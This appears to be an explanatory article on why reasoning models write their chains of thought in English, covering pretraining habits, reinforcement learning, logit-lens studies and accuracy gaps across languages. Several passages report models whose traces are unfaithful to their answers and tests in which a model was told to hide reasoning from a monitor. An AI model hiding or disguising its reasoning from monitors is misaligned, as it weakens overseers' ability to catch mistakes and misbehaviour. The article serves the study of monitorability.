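# Why AI models reason in English: pretraining habits or reinforcement learning

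## The language a model reasons in, and the two explanations for it

Developers now train many language models to write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasoning models reason mostly in English, even when the question is in another language. Suppose someone asks in Ukrainian what a 400-hryvnia coat costs after a 15% discount and then another 10% off the reduced price. A typical reasoning model writes in English that 15% of 400 is 60, which leaves 340, and that 10% of 340 is 34. It then replies in Ukrainian that the coat costs 306 hryvnias. The arithmetic doesn't require English, and a reader who knows only Ukrainian can't check the steps.

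The text a model writes between question and answer is its reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. The reasoning language is the human language, or mix of languages, in that trace. It is usually English, though Chinese appears in some models. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) tested two leading model families and found that even the most advanced models often reverted to English or produced fragmentary reasoning in other languages.

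On the imitation account, models reason in English out of a habit they keep from learning to predict human text. On the optimisation account, they reason in whatever language training for correct answers selects. The difference matters because people and monitoring software read reasoning traces to catch mistakes and misbehaviour. Further training may remove the habit if habit alone keeps traces in English, but if models use English because it works, it should last as long as it works better than the alternatives.

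### The written trace and the activations behind it

The claim that a model reasons in English can be about the trace, which is the reasoning it writes out, or about the computation that produces the trace. A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose each new token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers, called activations, into another. One trip through the stack is a forward pass, which Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, compares to a snap answer. Chain of thought adds a journal, in which the model writes down an intermediate thought that becomes input to the next pass. This repeats until the model is ready to answer.

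A model's written reasoning is in a human language, so anyone who knows that language can read it. Its activations are lists of numbers and aren't in any language in the ordinary sense. Researchers can still work out which words are closest to the activations in the middle layers, and the language of those words is called the model's latent language.

The language of a model's trace can differ from its latent language. A model might write a whole trace in Ukrainian while its middle-layer representations are closest to English words. English in the middle layers would then not explain an English trace, since the same layers would also be used for Ukrainian ones. Inferring the latent language from the trace is also unreliable, because training could switch a model's traces from Ukrainian to English by changing little more than their opening words, leaving the middle layers much as they were.

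Traces also leave out some of what determines a model's answer. Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one production model but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

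The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, gives a more recent example. Testers asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else in its trace. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition maths problems with no trace at all. It estimated the model's time horizon (roughly, how long a person takes on problems the model gets right half the time) at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

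OpenAI took harder maths problems, which took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told the model to solve them secretly while it did a programming job. A monitor that could read everything the model wrote caught it every time, and OpenAI concludes that Astra cannot hide reasoning it needs. So the model still needs the trace on long problems, and the language of the trace could plausibly affect the answer there, though it may make no difference on an easy problem like the price of a coat.

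### What each training stage scores

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model reads a huge body of text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. Its loss on a text is

−Σ log *p*(*xₜ* | *x₁*, …, *xₜ₋₁*),

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that really came next. Language enters this score at every step. After half a sentence of Ukrainian the next word is probably Ukrainian, and after a page of English mathematics the next line is probably English, so a model that guesses the wrong language pays for it. The product of this stage is the base model.

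In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses that the developer has chosen. The score usually uses the same formula as in pretraining, applied to the words of the response. If the examples include reasoning traces in English, every English word in them is a target, and the model scores worse if it assigns a higher probability to continuing in Ukrainian.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model learns from its own attempts instead of copying examples. Each attempt, called a rollout, consists of a trace and an answer. A checker compares the answer with a known solution or runs the model's program against tests. Training then makes the tokens of successful rollouts more likely and those of failed ones less likely. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of 2025 in a year-end review that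 Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Karpathy wrote that models trained this way develop strategies on their own that look like reasoning to humans, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

With a reward for correctness alone, the calculation is as bare as it could be. Write *q* for the question, *z* for the trace, *a* for the answer and *a\** for the right answer. Then

*R*(*q*, *z*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = *a\**, and 0 otherwise.

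The trace *z* appears only on the left side of the equation. A rollout that reaches the answer of 306 hryvnias scores 1 whether it reasons in Ukrainian, English, Chinese or a mix of the three. A rollout that ends at 300 scores 0, however well it reads. Developers can add other terms, such as a bonus for staying in the user's language or a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from an earlier version of itself. Without these terms, the language of the trace has no direct effect on the score.

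Not every model goes through all of these stages in order. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight from a base model, without first training it on example traces, and the model's reasoning mixed languages.

### Habit or selection

An essay on the web forum LessWrong argues that models reason in English only because developers trained them to imitate human text. It claims that reinforcement learning does nothing to preserve this habit, because it rewards only the right answer. As evidence, the author notes that R1-Zero sometimes drifted into Chinese or random tokens mid-trace, and that a friend saw a Russian word in the reasoning of OpenAI's o1. Since most models still reason in English, the author concludes that the habits of next-token prediction have so far outweighed the pull of reinforcement learning. The author hopes this will last but does not expect it to.

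The argument can be made stronger than it is in the essay, because reinforcement learning starts from a model with settled habits and learns only from the rollouts that model writes. If 99 traces in 100 open in English, the checker rarely scores a Ukrainian one, so a Ukrainian style of reasoning that might have worked just as well is never properly tested. A KL penalty makes those habits even harder to change. English could then persist through a lot of reinforcement learning because nothing discourages it, even if it is no better than other languages.

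The weak step in the essay is the inference from "the reward ignores language" to "the reward gives no reason to choose English". A model might solve 70 problems in 100 when it reasons in English and 55 when it reasons in Ukrainian. Although the checker ignores language, English rollouts would then receive more reward, and training that reinforces successful rollouts would tend to reinforce English too. This argument depends only on an accuracy gap, and there is good evidence of one. Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, found that reasoning in English generally gives more correct answers, by a margin that grows as the tasks get more complex. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, prompting models to reason in the user's language made the traces easier to follow but the answers less accurate. In at least one training run with Ukrainian questions, the traces shifted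 into English as reinforcement learning went on.

In its strongest form, the optimisation account predicts that a model will reason in whatever language earns the most reward, whether that is English, Chinese, a mixture, or something that is not a human language. R1-Zero's mixed-language traces therefore fit this account at least as well as they fit the essay's view.

Both accounts depend on pretraining, which makes them easy to confuse. A model that has read far more English than Ukrainian will be more inclined to write English, and it will probably also be better at mathematics in English. In the imitation account, the model reasons in English because of that inclination, which reinforcement learning leaves alone. In the optimisation account, reinforcement learning acts on the difference in skill. A finished model would reason in English under either account, so the many surveys showing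 that models default to English cannot settle which is right. The essay's claim that reinforcement learning offers no reason to prefer English looks too strong, given the accuracy gap. Its claim that habit has been the main cause so far could still be right, especially for models that had little reinforcement learning or whose gap is small.

Supervised training on reasoning traces is a third possible explanation. Many models go through it before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, on what it called "human-friendly cold-start data". The company's stated reason, quoted by jyesawtellrickson in *LLM Readability as a Tool*, was to make the reasoning more readable. Developers also train smaller models on traces written by larger ones, and copying thousands of English traces is enough to explain why a small model reasons in English.

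This third influence doesn't fit neatly into either account. The model learns by imitation, but it imitates examples that somebody picked, perhaps because they were readable or because English traces were already available. If the examples came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, their English may result from selection during that model's training. The choice of examples may also explain some of the differences between developers' models. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that traces from R1, R1-Zero and QwQ (a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba) often include nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, while those from Anthropic's Claude models are notably easier to read. This difference is consistent with Anthropic having shaped its traces more heavily, though legibility scores alone cannot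 prove that.

### Who can see the traces in late 2026

Testing any of this on a particular model requires reading its traces, and almost nobody outside the developer can do that for the strongest models. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, which covers its current flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary written by a different model. By default, recent Claude models return an empty field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning that only Anthropic's servers can decrypt.

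AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking and that the Claude 4 models switched to summaries. Anthropic says it summarises the thinking to prevent misuse. One worry is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's output. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* also gives distillation as the reason customers using Fable 5.2 can no longer edit the conversation around a block of reasoning and continue from there.

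OpenAI similarly does not expose raw reasoning tokens and sends a summary only to customers who request one, according to *Reasoning models*, its developer guide covering GPT-5.5. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Google also offers "thought summaries" for its Gemini 3 series, condensed from the model's raw thoughts.

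Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies hosting its open-weight gpt-oss models can pass on the raw trace, which OpenAI does not provide for the models on its own servers. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, says in *Reasoning Tokens* that most models and providers return reasoning text, with OpenAI's o-series among the exceptions. That text is not always a raw trace. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* describes a software library that puts reasoning output from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and others into the same field, so a customer may see a raw trace from one company and a summary from another.

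A summary of a model's reasoning is almost useless for determining which language the model reasons in. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Is it possible to control the language of thinking summaries?*, a user with a Spanish-language browser reports that when they gave ChatGPT instructions in French, it answered in French but the summaries appeared in Spanish. When the same user used OpenAI's API with everything in French, the summaries were in English. This is one person's experience, but it shows that the language of a summary can depend on settings unrelated to the reasoning trace.

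Developers publish more about the style of the traces than about the choice of language. The sample traces in the Astra card are in clipped English. GPT-5.5, given a physics problem and an odd formatting rule, begins "We need answer multiple choice. Need follow weird instruction". In the same card, OpenAI reports the AI Security Institute's finding that Astra's raw reasoning is more compressed than that of earlier models and has more phrases whose meaning is unclear, but is generally still understandable. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 likewise describes the reasoning text of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser than before, with more jargon. Neither description covers which language a model reasons in when the question is in Ukrainian. People without a developer's access who want to find out, and especially those who want to watch the language change during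 training, have to work with open-weight models, which are some months behind the best closed ones.

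## What pretraining does to a model's internal language

Open-weight models also let researchers examine activations, not just the reasoning trace. If a model's middle layers are biased towards English before any reinforcement learning, the bias must come from pretraining. Most of the evidence comes from one tool, the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described on LessWrong in 2020.

### How the logit lens works

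A model's activations for each token are a list of numbers. In the largest version of Llama-2, a model family from Meta, the list has 8,192 entries and passes through 80 layers. The model makes its prediction only after the last one. It multiplies the list by an output matrix, which produces a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. If *h*ⱼ stands for the list after layer *j* and *U* for the output matrix, the model's actual prediction is

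softmax(*U h*₈₀),

where softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities adding up to 1.

The list has the same length after every layer, so a researcher can apply *U* early. The result at layer 50, softmax(*U h*₅₀), is roughly the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. The researcher then reads off the most probable words and notes which language they belong to. (Logits are the raw scores, hence the name.)

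*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to Llama-2 on prompts that contain no English. English made up 89.7% of the model's training text and Chinese 0.13%, which was still 2.6 billion tokens. One prompt lists four French words, each followed by its Chinese translation, then gives "fleur" and leaves the Chinese blank. The model correctly finishes with 花, the Chinese for "flower", but in the middle layers the lens shows the English word "flower".

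The team tested 139 Chinese words in this way, choosing words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so that they could compare the two probabilities directly. In the 80-layer model, translation into Chinese had three phases. Up to layer 40, the lens showed nothing useful, and the probabilities were nearly even across the vocabulary (an entropy of about 14 bits, where a perfectly even spread would give 15). From layer 41 to layer 70, the probability was concentrated on a few words, and the English word was more probable than the Chinese one. In the last ten layers, the Chinese word became more probable.

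English also came first when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese description. When it only repeated a Chinese word, Chinese rose alongside English. The researchers suspect that tokens explain the difference. Every Chinese word in the test was a single token, compared with 13% of the Russian words, and the detour through English seemed weaker for words that had their own token.

### Concepts or English words

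Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle layers hold concepts, and that the concept of a flower lies closer to "flower" than to 花 because the model saw so much more English in training. They think it goes too far to say that the model translates the French into English, works on the English, and then translates the result into Chinese. The lens detects only the part of the activations that affects token scores, so they measured how large that part is. On a scale where a typical output token would score 100%, the activations stayed near 20% until layer 70 and rose to about 30% as Chinese became dominant. The lens therefore misses much of what the middle layers carry.

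*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) makes the stronger claim that models select their most important words in a space centred on English. The study looked at whole sentences instead of single words. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". The lens did not show English equivalents first for small grammatical words such as "du" and "le".

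They then had four models write 720 sentences each and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in the layers before the word itself. For Mandarin the share was 71% in Google's Gemma 2 27B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which its developers trained on 23 languages. Words with the same spelling in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch, inflate the counts for European languages but not for Mandarin.

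Finding an English word in a model's layers doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Schut and colleagues also tested this with steering vectors, which are directions added to the model's activations while it writes. Subtracting the activations for "hate" from those for "love", for example, gives a direction that pushes the text towards love. The team built vectors for 72 words from sentences in five languages and checked whether the chosen word appeared in the model's output. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with vectors from the language the model was writing in.

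This result is hard to reconcile with fully language-neutral concepts, since the language of the source sentences should then make little difference. The result is weaker evidence that models think in English words. Vectors for the same concept were fairly similar across languages, and the English ones may work best because the model has learned English most precisely. Both papers' results fit a shared space that leans towards English. That lean matters more for explaining the origin of the reasoning language than whether we call the contents of the space concepts or words.

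### Changing the training data

If English text causes the lean, a model trained on less English should lean less. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models of the same size trained on very different amounts of Japanese: Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp. Swallow is Llama-2 with further pretraining on 100 billion tokens, mostly Japanese, added to Llama-2's original 2 trillion. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

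| Model | Pretraining text | Middle layers when the answer is in Japanese | Middle layers when the answer is in French or Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2's text, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese | English and Japanese, with English generally ahead |
| LLM-jp | 50% English, 50% Japanese | Mostly Japanese | More English for French, more Japanese for Chinese |

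Swallow is the most informative of the three because it began as Llama-2. Training it on only 5% more text was enough to make Japanese visible in the middle layers. But the developers also added about 11,000 tokens to the vocabulary, so some of the change may come from having more whole-word tokens for Japanese.

When the correct answer is a Japanese word, Japanese in the middle layers might only mean that the model has settled on its output early. French and Chinese answers are a better test, since neither English nor Japanese is the right output there. In LLM-jp, Japanese led when the answer was in Chinese, and English led when it was in French. The model's training text had equal amounts of English and Japanese, so similarity to the target language seems to have decided which one led. Swallow's translations between French and Chinese don't fit this pattern, because Japanese was stronger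 when the output was French. Zhong and colleagues suggest that French–Chinese word pairs in the training data could be responsible, but they had no way to check.

They also asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the month in which the Japanese school year starts. The middle layers favoured answers that fit the culture of the latent language, and later layers moved towards the answer for the country in question. So the latent language can affect the content of an early prediction as well as its wording.

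Three existing models differ in many ways besides their text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own small models on five languages and varied the share of English from 90% down to 20%. They then trained a second network to break the activations into features, each of which responds to a particular pattern in the text. For each feature *f*, they worked out what share *p* of its activity came from each language *l*, and calculated

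*H*(*f*) = −Σ *pₗ*(*f*) log *pₗ*(*f*).

A feature that responds only to French scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five languages gets the highest possible score.

In their 12-layer models, the scores were low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end, whatever the share of English. A model trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese had the same pattern, with its peak at layers 5 and 6, so a shared middle doesn't depend on English. As English grew from a fifth of the text to nine-tenths, the overlap between the other languages' features and the English ones rose from 77% to 84%. That is a modest change for such a large difference in data, though these models have only about 178 million parameters and larger ones may behave differently.

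*Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) used an even more tightly controlled experiment to test whether training on a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. For instance, a model also trained on Chinese might represent "wedding dress" as closer to red and further from white. The study trained 40 models with the same design and source of data, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages, including Ukrainian.

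Two models that train separately arrange their activations differently even if they have learned the same things. The researchers therefore rotated one model's activations to match the other's on 3,000 common English words. They then compared the positions of 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts such as red and white. Finally, they subtracted the typical difference between English-only models that started from different random numbers:

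Δ = *D*(English-only, bilingual) − *D*(English-only, English-only).

A Δ of zero would mean the second language made no more difference than chance. The median was 0.16 when both models were trained on the same amount of English, and 0.18 when they also shared no English documents. On average, the effect was largest in the middle layers. It was already present after 500 training steps, when the team first saved the models.

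So English shapes how a model represents other languages, and a second language also changes the middle layers, even when the model is reading English. Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure latent language or anything the models wrote, and they trained each bilingual combination from only one random start. Their result supports the general claim that the mix of pretraining text shapes the middle layers, but it can't show how strongly a particular mix makes a model favor English.

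### How much the logit lens exaggerates

The output matrix is designed for the last layer and may not give sensible results forty layers earlier. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, examined the same activations with different tools and found that the answer depended heavily on the tool. One alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer before it applies the output matrix. Another doesn't use words, but groups the activations that each language typically produces and checks which group a new activation resembles most.

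On exam questions in ten languages, none of them English, the plain logit lens gave the most weight to English, while the tuned lens and the grouping method gave more weight to the language of the question. But both alternatives have their own biases. The tuned lens learns to predict the final layer's output, so it may hide English that the intermediate layers really use, which is why Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it. The grouping method learns from the activations that each input language produces, so it may mostly detect the language of the input. Nobody knows a model's true latent language, and Bayazit and colleagues say they cannot tell which tool comes closest to it.

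The tools can also give different results without any of them being wrong. An activation could resemble the ones that Ukrainian text usually produces and still be closest to an English word. If "latent language" means the language of the nearest words, it describes what the output matrix can extract from the middle layers. Finding that this language is English doesn't show that the model's computation takes place in English.

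Comparisons between models are more reliable, because the same tool's bias affects each of them. Bayazit and colleagues found that when models translated between languages other than English, Llama-2 kept the most probability on English words, Aya-23 kept less, and Apertus, an open model with broad multilingual training, kept the least. This agrees with the Japanese comparison, and together they are good evidence that latent language largely follows the pretraining data, even if the plain lens overstates how English it is.

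Bayazit and colleagues also followed two models through pretraining, from about 210 billion tokens to 4 trillion. In OLMo-2, which learned mainly from English, the share of prompts on which decoded words pointed clearly to the wrong language gradually rose. In Apertus, the results changed sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through. A model's latent language can therefore change during pretraining, and in both models most of the change was in the late layers.

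### Does a steady latent language help?

If a latent language helps a model answer questions, disturbing it should make the answers worse. Ozaki, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, using one-word translation questions and questions about geography and culture. Before each question, they inserted passages in English, Japanese or Chinese that urged the model to act as if it were in a particular place. The passages filled 20% to 100% of the maximum input length. They then compared accuracy with a score that rises when the latent language becomes less stable from layer to layer.

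Instability and accuracy didn't reliably move together. On one set of English questions with Chinese passages, the instability score of the Japanese model LLM-jp-3 rose from 0.04 to 0.13, while its accuracy stayed at around 10%. With English questions and English passages, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 fell from 29% to 12%, although its instability score remained at 0.02. In other combinations, accuracy fell as instability rose, with a correlation as strong as −0.97.

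Ozaki and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't always need a consistent latent language to perform well. The LLM-jp-3 result supports this, but accuracy was so low that it could not have fallen much. The Gemma result shows instead that a stable latent language doesn't protect a model from getting worse. Each correlation is also based on only five amounts of inserted text. The experiment gives little reason to think that English in the middle layers is essential, at least for questions with one-word answers. It leaves open whether using English there helps a model over the many steps of a maths problem.

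### From a single word to a long trace

Pretraining alone can produce a preference for English inside the model. Harrasse and colleagues trained small models only to predict text, and the models' features moved closer to the English ones as the share of English in that text grew. This internal preference isn't enough to show which language a model will use in a written trace. In the "fleur" example, the middle layers favoured English, but the model still wrote Chinese.

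A model's output language seems to be set in its late layers. When Harrasse and colleagues switched off one language's features in the last layers and switched on another's, the word in the new language became a much more likely output. They usually had to adjust other features or the strength of the change to get exactly the right word. If larger models work similarly, training could change the language of a reasoning trace without changing the shared middle layers very much.

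Most lens studies also look at a single prediction or the words of a short sentence, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens. A trace that starts in English will probably continue in English, and these studies don't explain why it started in English. A base model might do so because it imitates the worked maths solutions in its training data, most of which were in English, whatever its middle layers looked like.

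The lean toward English could still affect the reasoning trace indirectly, by making some languages harder to reason in. If a model forms a concept in shared middle layers and then has to express it in Ukrainian, with weaker late-layer features and words split into more tokens, each step would carry a slightly higher risk of error than in English. Harrasse and colleagues found some support for this: when they gave their model extra training in Arabic, Chinese or German, the late layers changed most. If the same holds for large models, pretraining would help create the accuracy gap that the optimisation account relies on. An English lean therefore doesn't favour the imitation account over the optimisation account.

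In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) used the lens on reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training Llama and Qwen models on R1's traces. When the largest of these worked on logic puzzles in Hindi, most layers favoured words in the Latin alphabet, and Hindi script appeared only in the final layers. On harder puzzles, the Latin alphabet became more common in both the layers and the written traces. For Hindi and Arabic puzzles, the correlations between the two ranged from 0.72 to 0.996.

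Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the traces reflect an internal preference. The result does suggest that latent language and reasoning language are linked, but the correlations cover only seven difficulty levels, and difficulty could be shifting both in the same direction. The models also learned their reasoning style by copying R1, so we can't tell from their layers what pretraining or reinforcement learning contributed. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used the lens on reasoning models in 11 languages, but to find the layer at which the correct answer becomes likely, not which language the layers favour.

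A comparison of one model's latent language before and after reinforcement learning would help most. Bayazit and colleagues compared base models with versions that had been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. They had expected a shift towards English and found very little, but instruction tuning is different from reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to hard problems.

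*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) applied the lens to a Japanese-trained model that reasons mostly in English, and to a version of it that Jinnai had trained to reason in Japanese. The two models looked similar through most of the layers at the first word of the trace on science questions in English. They separated only in the last few layers, where the original moved towards English and the retrained version moved away from it. This fits the idea that the late layers determine the language of the trace.

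Jinnai thinks the change goes deeper than that, partly because the top words in the retrained model looked mostly Japanese from the early layers onwards. His measurements can't confirm this, since Japanese and Chinese share many characters and he could only separate English from everything else. He had also trained the model on example traces in Japanese and then rewarded it for using Japanese, so the comparison shows what happens when a developer trains a model to use a particular language. No published study appears to compare a model's latent language before and after reinforcement learning for correct answers alone.

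## How much accuracy depends on the language of reasoning

An English lean in the middle layers matters to the optimisation account only if it produces an accuracy gap. For a given model and set of questions, the gap for a language *l* is

*G*(*l*) = *P*(correct | trace in English) − *P*(correct | trace in *l*).

Published estimates of how much accuracy models lose by reasoning in another language instead of English range from slightly below zero to above 40 percentage points. Much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers got the models to reason in the other language.

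### Which languages models fall back on

In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave open-weight models questions in several languages and recorded the language of their reasoning traces. Two of the larger models, QwQ-32B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoned in English whatever the question's language. In over 90% of cases, the trace and the answer were in different languages. Swahili and Telugu questions consistently led to English traces. With Japanese and Korean questions, models either stayed in the question's language or switched to a better-resourced one such as Chinese. Tam and colleagues call English and Chinese "reasoning hubs".

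Models often don't reason in the language they are told to use. *When Models Reason in Your Language* tested six models by telling them which language to think in. The largest of those that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, with 32 billion parameters, used the requested language on only 46% of problems from AIME, an American maths competition. When told to think in the language of the question, it wrote English 97% of the time for French questions, and for Japanese questions it wrote 80% of its traces in Chinese and 9% in Japanese.

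More pretraining in a language makes a model more likely to use it. Jinnai counted the reasoning traces that contained any Japanese, even a single character, on a set of hard science questions. When the questions were in Japanese, the share was 34% for Qwen3-8B and 73% for a Swallow version of the same model, which had further pretraining on Japanese and then learned to reason in English. When the questions were in English, neither model used any Japanese. This looks like habit, but the counts don't show whether the models would have got more answers right in English.

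### Forcing a model out of English

To measure the accuracy gap, researchers need traces in languages that models rarely reason in unprompted. Most use language forcing, a term from *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025). The researcher writes the first few words of the trace, just after the special marker that opens it, and the model tends to continue in the same language. Tam and colleagues used "Okay" for English, "嗯" for Chinese and "まず" for Japanese, choosing openings already common in each language's traces.

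Changing the language a model reasons in takes a strong cue. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* found that a translated "wait" left every Bengali and Swahili trace in English, whereas a Japanese opening phrase produced Japanese traces 99.6% of the time.

Tam and colleagues forced four models to reason either in English or in the question's language on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. For five of the seven languages they tested, the table gives accuracy when reasoning in English minus accuracy when reasoning in the question's language, in percentage points. A negative number means accuracy was higher in the question's language.

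| Model | Chinese | Spanish | Russian | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.2 | 33.4 | 19.0 | 42.0 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −1.4 | 22.2 | 0.2 | 21.6 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.8 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.0 | 7.2 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 42.8 |

Harder problems seem to widen the accuracy gap. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, a forced opening raised the 32-billion-parameter model's compliance on AIME from 46% to 98%, while its accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On grade-school problems, its accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%. These figures compare reasoning in a mixture of languages with reasoning almost entirely in the requested language, so they don't directly estimate *G*.

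The most detailed study is *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* by Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025). They asked models questions in nine languages and compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the question's language. They used DeepSeek's R1-trained Qwen models, which range from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, so that size varied while the later training stayed the same. Larger models were much more accurate when they reasoned in English about foreign-language questions. Accuracy improved far less with size when they reasoned in the question's language, and it stayed near zero on AIME for Marathi, Telugu and Swahili. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 28.8 points lower on average when it reasoned in the question's language than when it reasoned in English. In all nine languages, it did no better than the 7-billion-parameter model did working entirely in English.

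### Misreading the question

A model can score low on Swahili questions even when it reasons in English, so the language of the trace isn't always the cause. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, studied models whose traces stayed in English throughout. On a set of easier maths problems, Qwen3-4B got 96.5% right in English and 29.3% in Swahili. When the researchers started each trace with a correct English translation of the question, the Swahili score rose to 88.0%.

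They also checked whether the model was finding the right answer in its trace and then failing to give it in the reply. To share out the credit, they averaged the gain from the translation with and without this second correction. If *S*₀ is the original accuracy, *S*ᵤ the accuracy with the translation, *S*ₜ the accuracy when they took the answer from the trace, and *S*ᵤₜ the accuracy with both, the part due to misunderstanding is

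½[(*S*ᵤ − *S*₀) + (*S*ᵤₜ − *S*ₜ)].

For Swahili this is ½[(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)], or about 58.6 of the 67.2 points separating Swahili from English. Reinforcement learning can't recover those points by moving traces into English, because the traces were already in English. Comparing the two trace languages requires using the same questions for both, as Tam and Barua did. Surveys that report only how well a model does "in Swahili" mix the effect of the question's language with that of the trace's language.

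### How much of the answer depends on the trace

The language of the trace can matter only as far as the answer depends on the trace. For *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, researchers cut traces off at various points and made the model answer at once. If *a*(*r*) is the accuracy when the model sees a fraction *r* of its trace, their summary score is the area under the curve,

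∫₀¹ *a*(*r*) d*r*,

which is high when the model can answer correctly from a small part of the trace.

On grade-school maths, the 32-billion-parameter R1-trained model scored 0.75 in English, 0.70 in Chinese and 0.38 in Swahili. In English, French and Chinese, it solved roughly a fifth of the problems with no reasoning trace. On AIME, the English score was 0.18. It dropped to 0.06 when the researchers discounted correct answers already in the visible part of the trace, and no other language was above 0.04.

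So the model, like GPT-6 Astra, needs its trace mainly on hard problems, which would explain why changing the language lowers accuracy only a little on grade-school maths but a lot on AIME. The comparison between languages is less useful here because the question and the trace changed language together, and because the area also shrinks when the model gets fewer problems right with the whole trace.

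### Why forcing can overstate the gap

Language forcing makes a model write text that its training didn't prepare it for. DeepSeek's smaller models learned to reason from R1's traces, which were mostly in English or Chinese. Forcing one of these models to reason in Telugu therefore tests both how well it reasons in Telugu and how well it can produce thousands of tokens in an unfamiliar style. The errors Barua and colleagues found suggest that both matter. Failures such as endless repetition made up 0.7% of errors in English traces and 11.3% in the other languages.

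Scoring can exaggerate the gap further. Barua and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if less than 90% of the response was in the required language. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 6% on AIME in Japanese, but only a quarter of its responses met the language rule. The others often failed it because the model had switched to Chinese. Most of the answers after such a switch were wrong anyway, so the rule explains only part of the low score. Formatting can also distort scores. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a model trained to reason in Greek scored 56.2%, but 70.2% of its responses lacked the answer line that the scoring program looked for.

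Forcing a model to reason in another language can also make the accuracy gap look too small. *ExpLang* (2026) points out that the model may switch back to English and still get credit for a right answer. The measured gap therefore depends partly on how researchers handled traces that weren't in the requested language.

Barua and colleagues tested the effect of practice directly. They trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 1,000 reasoning traces each. One copy learned from the English originals and the others from translations into the nine languages. When forced to reason in those languages on MATH-500, the English-trained copy averaged 33.4%, while the copies trained on translations averaged 78.3%. Some of the improvement came from staying in the required language, but the result shows how much a little practice can narrow the accuracy gap that appears when a model is forced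 to reason in a language other than English.

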